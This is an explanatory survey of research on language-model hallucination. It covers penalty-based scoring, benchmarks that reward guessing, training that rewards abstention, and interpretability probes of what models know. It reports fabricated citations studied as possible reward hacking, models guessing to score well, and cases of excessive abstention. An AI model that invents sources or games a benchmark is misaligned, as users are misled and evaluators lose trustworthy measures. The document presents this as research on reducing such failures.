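Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses more, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that abstaining would earn no points. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and narrowly overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against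 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. The two models evidently know about the same amount and differ mainly in how often they guess.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Deducting points for errors changes the best strategy. If each wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average. To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, the examiner sets the penalty at $L=t/(1-t)$. The average score for a guess is then

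$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Abstaining still earns 0, so the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident.

At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by guessing, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 on average, so it should answer. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints this penalty as 2, although the formula beside it gives 3 and the *Nature* version has the right number. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point would fall to two-thirds, and a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 on average by guessing instead of losing 0.2.

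Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, the break-even confidence is again 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 − *τ*, an error loses *τ* and an abstention earns 0. The average score for answering is then *p* − *τ*. The paper also cautions that a scoring rule supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

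Penalties of this kind are common in human exams. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams use or have used them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how AI researchers apply them. Evaluators would state the penalty in the question itself, which the *Nature* version calls an "open rubric", and would do this in the mainstream tests that developers already report, not only in specialised hallucination tests.

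Stating the penalty for errors matters because the right confidence threshold depends on the situation. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If the penalty is stated, a single model could in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. The model must abstain when its chance of being right is below the threshold, but it doesn't have to report that chance as a percentage.

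Models sometimes abstain even when nobody states a rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that, on questions of average difficulty, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. By the formula above, that threshold would be right for a penalty of about 0.63 points per error. A model trained perfectly for accuracy alone would have a threshold of zero, so Gemma's training evidently encouraged some caution.

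Even when a prompt states the threshold, a model that abstains more often isn't necessarily applying it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models with several wordings of the same rule, some in points and some as a direct instruction to abstain below a given probability. One version also supplies a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, so the model only has to compare two numbers, without estimating its own confidence.

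### How popular tests score abstention

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four leaderboards prominent in mid-2025: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". Some, such as the science test GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without that option. SWE-bench grades software fixes by running tests on them, so a faulty fix scores the same as "I don't know".

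WildBench, the exception, uses a judge model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply gets 5 or 6 even if it contains hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

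The review covers only a few prominent tests, and the wider HELM collection includes some that reward "I don't know". In one question from HELM's bias test, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing. The correct answer to who probably planted the bomb is that nobody can tell. But such tests seldom appear in headline rankings, and a model that abstains more can score higher on them while scoring lower on most of the others.

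### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to find out whether scoring could discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the software returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

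The researchers tried this both with the scoring rule hidden and with it stated after each question. The table gives the average score per question, first for a single answer and then with the check. "No penalty" is ordinary accuracy, and "penalty 1" deducts a point for each error.

| Model | Hidden, no penalty | Hidden, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
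| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule hidden, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models. When two answers disagree, one may still be right, and replacing it with "I don't know" loses a point. Judging by Gemini's figures, the check cut its wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and its correct answers from 71% to 61%. Most users would probably prefer the version with the check, but a developer who ranked the two by accuracy would reject it.

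When the scoring rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. If each error is penalized one point, the check gains more by removing wrong answers than it loses by removing correct ones. If errors carry no penalty, the model should never abstain under that rule, so the software instead has it pick the better of the two answers, which raises accuracy slightly.

The table also shows that disclosure is only part of the explanation. At a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the rule was hidden, so the penalty alone was enough. With no penalty, the method that won under stated rules differed somewhat from the one that lost under hidden rules, because it chose between answers instead of abstaining. The experiment therefore shows that open rubrics would let a developer adopt the two-answer method without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show the same for abstaining.

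Stating the rule alone, without any check, raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18, and models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold went up. But they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Fake citations before and after post-training

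If post-training rewards answers that look good, it may also encourage models to invent sources, because a fake reference is as convincing as a real one to a reader who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea on open models in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to represent. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model.

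The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known sources, 100 about real but rarely cited sources, and 100 about sources that do not exist. Twelve models answered them, in three series built on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Each series runs from the pretrained base model through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and preference optimisation (favouring the answers people or graders prefer) to the final release. Each model answered four versions of each prompt, which produced 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations in total. Software looked up each citation in bibliographic and legal databases, and a judge model with web search checked those the databases did not confirm.

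On questions about obscure but real sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. When Naboulsi added three more models, the share rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Part of the increase is because base models seldom cite anything. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release, so the base model's low fabrication rate doesn't show that it was careful.

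Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning. This weakens the argument that rewards cause it, because at that stage a model only imitates examples. Developers may still choose those examples because they lead to good scores, but the study did not test that.

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate in post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources gave about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. In a stricter analysis that omits a later correction to the citation checks, the gap between those two prompts shrinks from 28 points to 13 but remains clear.

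In the original base models, asking for citations had the opposite effect and lowered fabrication from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because the models stopped citing. But in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, a model added later, fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi does not know why.

Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure but real sources, where a model is unlikely to produce the right reference and inventing one is most advantageous. But fabrication rose at about the same rate for well-known sources. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known sources.

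To test whether a careless grader would favour the post-trained models, Naboulsi trained a simple program to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, but in only 52%, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward based on the number of references would therefore favour models that fabricate more, but nobody has shown that the developers of these models used such a reward.

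Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following could also explain the data. Post-trained models are better at doing what people ask, and a model that tries to supply two sources without remembering any will invent them, even if training never rewarded invention. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing the reward during training.

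The percentages are approximate. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking process caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were in fact fabricated. The largest models tested have 72 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to today's leading commercial systems.

### Training that rewards abstention

Several other groups have changed the reward directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two schemes for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The ordinary scheme gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The TruthRL scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above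 50%.

Their algorithm has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ become more likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Under the ordinary scheme both get −1, so training favors neither. Under the three-way scheme the abstention scores above the group average and becomes more likely. If the group contains a correct answer and an abstention, the correct answer becomes more likely instead, which makes the model less likely to abstain on questions it can answer.

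The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, the ordinary reward raised correct answers by about 5 points and wrong answers by 10, because the model stopped abstaining altogether, as expected from the scoring argument. Compared with the ordinary reward, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds, but it also lowered correct answers by 6 points without documents and 8 points with them.

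Teaching the model to abstain by example worked less well here. Wei and colleagues found questions that the model failed in all 256 attempts and trained it to answer "I don't know" to them. Without documents, the trained model answered only 19.9% of questions correctly and still got 33.5% wrong.

The reward for abstaining has to be set carefully. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied it for two small models on four-option medical exam questions, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. With a reward *r* for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + *r*)/2. At *r* = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, which a random guess among four options already reaches, and neither model abstained. At *r* = 0.3 the threshold is 65%, and Qwen3-4B abstained on 41% of questions while its wrong answers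 fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

Its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost almost one correct answer for each error it avoided. Abstaining at random on 41% of questions would have been worse, removing about 28 points of correct answers and only 13 points of errors. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

With the same reward, the smaller Granite 2B model answered "I don't know" to every question. *KARL* (2026) explains how this kind of collapse can happen. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and abstentions. If the reward for abstaining is higher than the reward for an error, those groups make the model more likely to abstain. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards no longer differ from the average and the model stops learning.

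Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem with Granite, which never abstained after they trained it on open-ended mathematics. It had abstained on only 0.03% of questions before training, so the reinforcement learning algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward. Showing the model examples of "I don't know" before reinforcement learning fixed this, but the resulting model got only 35% of questions right, compared with 66% for the one that always answered.

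*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the same reward for a correct answer and an expression of uncertainty, and nothing for an error. A model could therefore earn the maximum reward by never answering. The paper's explanation for why this didn't happen is that answering when confident and abstaining otherwise required the smallest change to the model's existing behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of often obscure facts, and on 27.5% in GPQA, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

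A prompt can also change the incentive without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they would earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose 1 for an error and earn 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering earns more on average than abstaining only if the model is more than 70% likely to be right. They also asked for a confidence score and added general principles about honesty. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess afterwards to see whether it had withheld a correct answer.

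On PopQA, a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain made GPT-5 mini answer only 29% of questions and withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and kept 81% of its correct answers, although 36% of the answers it gave were still wrong. The plain instruction was useless on Llama 3 8B, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions. For GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues got slightly fewer errors by keeping the same share of answers, chosen by highest stated confidence, so announcing the points is not always the best method.

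### Whether scoring is the main cause

These experiments show that rewards can make a model guess more or less, but not that public benchmarks determine the rewards developers use. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms, but the paper doesn't include a test of this claim. The claim is plausible because companies advertise benchmark results. For example, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3 announcement for using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may well know how developers make these decisions.

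Other evidence suggests that the pressure is weaker than the argument implies. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions gave it a lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Developers can evidently accept lower accuracy to get fewer errors, at least on some tests. A convincing study would train several models the same way, use a different scoring rule to choose the final version of each, and compare how often those final versions hallucinate.

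Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer models that answer. Wei Xing argues in an essay for *The Conversation* that users want confident answers to any question, and that checking whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing. If so, changing the benchmarks would not be enough, because a product that often replies "I don't know" could lose customers to one that guesses. The objection is reasonable, but people's tolerance for abstention probably depends on the task. Someone checking a drug dose has more reason to accept "I don't know" than someone settling a bet. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions. Even a model that follows stated rules perfectly would then need to judge how cautious to be.

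*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that incentives shape behaviour without providing grounding, so hallucination must come from the architecture. It also questions whether a model's confidence reflects any access to the facts or only statistical regularities. No scoring rule can supply a birthday the model doesn't know, but the model can still abstain if it has some signal that is lower when it is likely to be wrong. A statistical regularity can be such a signal. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found a correlation of −0.97 between Gemma 3 27B's confidence and its error rate across 14 groups of answers. How far incentives can reduce hallucinations therefore depends on how well the model's internal signals predict its errors, and on whether the circuits that make it abstain respond to those signals.

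## What a model's internal signals show about its own knowledge

A model that never learned someone's birthday could "know" this in several senses. Its probabilities could be calibrated, so that no date gets much probability when the model is likely to be wrong. The numbers it computes on the way to an answer could differ detectably between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. Or it could accurately state how sure it is. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

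*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares ways to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. It measures them by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probability a model assigned to its own answer being correct had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. A classifier that read the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token, reached 0.58 to 0.72. Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 gave only 0.50 to 0.59. The models stated just 3 to 19 different numbers, even though the prompt told them to use the full range and avoid round figures.

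A model's stated confidence may instead track how ready it is to give an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, reported their confidence and later chose whether to pass the answer on to a user. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. A reported confidence of 95% may therefore be better evidence that the model will pass the answer on than that the answer is right.

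### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training and that developers don't understand most of them. In the research behind the article, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, handles questions about people. The researchers approximated parts of the network with a second network whose activity divides into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "Michael Jordan" or "first name". They could then follow which features strengthened or weakened others.

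One test question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude did not recognise the name. Without the chat format, it continued the text and wrote that Batkin plays pickleball, but as a chat assistant it apologised and declined to answer.

In the chat version, the conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default. The tokens of the name then activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. The topic of sport activates other features that favour naming a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger, so the reply begins "I apologize".

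If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate others that represent a known person and a known answer. These suppress both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they raised the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they lowered the same features during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

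The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers reduced that activation enough, Claude also declined to answer the question about Karpathy.

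The "known answer" features therefore seem to respond to the person more than to the particular fact. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai would fit this pattern, because his name appears on many papers but his birthday does not. Only a similar trace of DeepSeek-V3 could confirm this. The mechanism also implies that a model may be more likely to hallucinate about a half-familiar subject than about an invented one.

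*Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024) had already reported a similar signal, found with sparse autoencoders, another method for splitting a network's activity into features. Certain directions in the hidden states indicated whether a model recognised an athlete or a film. Pushing the hidden states along these directions could make the model refuse questions about subjects it recognised.

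These interventions are good evidence that the features affect the answer, but they don't fully explain it. Raising the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic's researchers also chose to report cases where their method worked, and they leave open whether the model has deeper access to its own knowledge or just makes a plausible guess from the name.

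### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token a score, called a logit, which software converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best-scoring token that starts an answer, $c^*$, with the best-scoring token that starts a phrase such as "I don't know", $a^*$:

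$$\Delta(x)=z_{c^*}(x)-z_{a^*}(x)$$

Here $z$ is the logit and $x$ is the question. A negative margin $\Delta$ means the model leans towards abstaining. The sign of the margin matched the model's actual behavior in 97.6% of cases.

The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. KUQ has questions with no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0 has passages that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue has multi-step questions, some with a necessary document removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

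Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, so the margin can be divided among the parts. These parts are attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token on its own. Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every part and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. The parts whose gates resisted form the "circuit", which contains a median of 5.2% of all parts.

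Contributions towards answering build up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model answers. Contributions towards abstaining come mostly after that and are often too small to outweigh them. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each group by up to three.

| Parts amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
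| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those that promote abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying either group reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as changing a threshold would. The first row also complicates the explanation that abstention signals are too weak, because these models declined nearly a third of the questions they should have answered. They did poorly both at answering the questions they should have answered and at declining the ones they should have declined.

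Switching off the parts that supposedly promote answering unexpectedly made the models answer more often. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17 on average. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts do much to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The label "commitment-promoting" is misleading because the gates classify a part by how its contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not by whether it pushes towards an answer.

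The circuit still improved decisions about whether to answer. A small classifier using the circuit's contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins, and cut wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier using the same number of randomly chosen parts got about 69%, so the choice of parts mattered. The circuit-based classifier beat HaMI, an existing detector that uses full hidden states, by only about two percentage points on average.

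The gains were smaller on datasets the classifier had not been trained on. Across ten of the original models and two larger ones, accuracy rose by an average of 6.9 points instead of 12.2. The average gain was about 9 points on SelfAware but less than 5 on HotpotQA, where Ministral 14B improved by 0.2.

The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Some can be recognised by their wording, or by a mismatch between the question and the passage. But a question about a real person's birthday looks the same whether or not the model has learned the date, so the result may not apply to the most familiar kind of hallucination.

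### Probes for truthfulness

A more common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts whether a statement is true. *Not One Belief* summarises the early work. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark found that a straight line through the space of hidden states could separate true statements from false ones, and Burns and colleagues found a similar signal without using labels. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is concentrated in the answer's tokens, and that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

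Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used an even simpler method. For each of 50 questions $Q$, they took the hidden state $h$ for the correct answer $A^+$ and subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers $w$:

$$d=h(Q,A^+)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{w}h(Q,w)$$

where $K$ is the number of wrong answers. Averaging $d$ over the 50 questions gives a direction, and a new answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it.

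A direction computed by comparing correct answers with blanks mostly reflects whether an answer is present. On a multiple-choice science test, that direction picked the right option 27.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for Gemma 2 2B's own probabilities and 66.5% for a direction computed by comparing correct answers with wrong ones.

The results were weaker for judging single answers, which is closer to what a user needs. Across models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the earlier claims should be read with caution.

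A direction that works on one task often fails on another. The direction from the science test helped with related school subjects, where it beat the model's own probabilities by 6 to 20 points, but not with TruthfulQA, the test of popular myths. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes generally fail on new tasks, although those trained on three sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, where probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on the exam questions in MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. These results suggest a signal shared by several kinds of factual recall, but not a general detector of truth.

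### Hidden states across layers

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, follow hidden states from one layer to the next. They define a default state for each layer by averaging the hidden states from about 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "Hello". In their theory, a model hallucinates when its hidden state comes close to this default and later layers pull it closer still. If every layer shrinks the distance by at least a factor $\alpha<1$, a state that starts within distance $r$ is at most

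$$\alpha^k r$$

from the default after $k$ layers. With $\alpha=0.8$, ten layers would shrink the distance to about a tenth, and little information specific to the question would be left.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the detection tests compare a hidden state with the average of known factual examples and the average of known hallucinations, rather than with the default state. The table gives the AUROC for the best layer.

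| Task | Four models, 1 to 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions (HaluEval) | 0.727–0.986 | 0.571 | 0.704 |
| Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 0.912–1.000 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.515–0.728 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 0.508–0.681 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Myths (TruthfulQA) | 0.607–0.771 | 0.944 | 0.939 |

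Cherukuri and Varshney expect short factual questions to be easier than summaries or myths, because a question with one right answer leaves less room for variation. Results for the four small models broadly fit this, but the two larger ones show the reverse pattern for short questions and myths. The scores of 1.000 on MuSiQue are also suspicious, because they occur in the first three layers, before the network has done much processing. The prompts for MuSiQue and the short questions insert an answer from the dataset, so wording differences between true and false answers could explain much of the separation.

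They also report that pushing hidden states towards the average hallucination makes hallucination more likely. However, they measure this likelihood with a classifier trained to tell the two groups of hidden states apart, so the push would raise it almost automatically. The tests that changed the model while it was generating text used only five prompts. This is weaker causal evidence than that from Anthropic's experiments, in which the intervention changed the answer itself.

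### What a probe may be reading

A probe can predict errors by detecting that a question is hard, without detecting anything specific to the model's own knowledge. *Knowing Without Naming* tested this by predicting a model's errors from the average failure rate of five other models on the same question. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the probe. The probe could still be useful in a product because it needs only one model, but most of what it detects could be difficulty that all the models share.

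*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Across different questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness that already accounted for difficulty. But they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

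The subject of a question can also predict whether the model will answer it wrongly. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the correct label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.9826. Adding hidden states to everything visible in the output raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.0289 for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama.

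*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The hidden states did encode whether the model was going to refuse or make something up. The paper's explanation is sensible: some part of the model's computation must produce a refusal, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world.

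Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model is already present in its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did follow, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, which looks like knowledge the model fails to use.

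However, the gap between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" already gave 0.887. "Yes" always scored higher, but generally by less when the conclusion was invalid. Requiring a larger gap for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the probe outperformed the logits by only 0.008. A developer with access to the logits could therefore recover most of the signal without reading hidden states.

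Part of the probe's success also came from plausibility. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, presumably because many false conclusions look odd on their own. When the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so some of the signal did depend on the logic.

Probes did worse when the models wrote their own conclusions. In the 4-billion-parameter version, ten visible features of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize without a probe.

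*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if a probe trains only on cases where the model answers truthfully, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are always the same. The probe may learn to predict either one, and researchers can tell which only by testing it on cases where the two differ.

Even a probe that reads correctness doesn't show that the model uses the signal. Testing that requires an intervention, as in the experiments on Claude and the commit-abstain circuit. In Kumaran's intervention on Gemma models, changing a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the models abstained. This links stated confidence to the decision to answer, but not to whether the answer is true.

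Most of this evidence comes from short answers by open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Researchers outside the companies can't read the hidden states of leading commercial models, so their evidence about those models is mostly behavioural. Hu and colleagues could not observe why frontier models chose the wrong scientist despite having the relevant facts. They tested three hidden-state detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same questions and got AUROCs between 0.569 and 0.657. On the questions where Llama had the relevant facts, the best detector reached 0.730.

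## What a hallucination rate measures

Researchers who can't read a commercial model's hidden states can still ask it questions and count the wrong answers. A hallucination rate is that count divided by a total, but researchers disagree about which total to use. The same answers can therefore give several rates, and the highest may be two or more times the lowest.

### One set of answers, three rates

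Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a factual test covering 41 topics from economically relevant fields. The model had to answer from its weights, without web search or other tools. It got 46.9% of the questions right and 26.5% wrong, and declined to answer the other 26.6%.

For every 1,000 questions, that makes 469 right answers, 265 wrong ones and 266 abstentions. Wrong answers are 26.5% of all questions. But the model attempted only 734 questions, so 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. There were 531 questions it didn't get right, and it gave a wrong answer to 265 of those, or 50%. If *c* is the share of questions answered correctly and *w* the share answered wrongly, the three rates are

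$$w,\qquad \frac{w}{c+w},\qquad \frac{w}{1-c}$$

Someone who plans to send the model thousands of similar questions can use the first rate to estimate how many false answers it will give. Someone judging a single answer needs the second. The third shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

Anthropic calls the first rate the most direct measure of factual hallucination. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that created the test, uses the third. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Sonnet 5's rate is therefore 26.5% by Anthropic's preferred measure and about 50% by Artificial Analysis's.

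The choice can also change which model looks better. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, give this comparison:

| | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Declined to answer | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 36% | 22% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 79% |

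Mythos 5 made fewer false statements than Sonnet 5, and its answers were more likely to be true. Its hallucination rate is still much higher by Artificial Analysis' definition, because it rarely abstains on questions it can't answer correctly. Anthropic says Sonnet 5's training run had problems in its second half, which may have affected the model's results.

### Accurate models and cautious models

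Artificial Analysis' formula would give a hallucination rate of 100% to a model that answered 2,999 of 3,000 questions correctly and one incorrectly, and a rate of zero to a model that declined every question.

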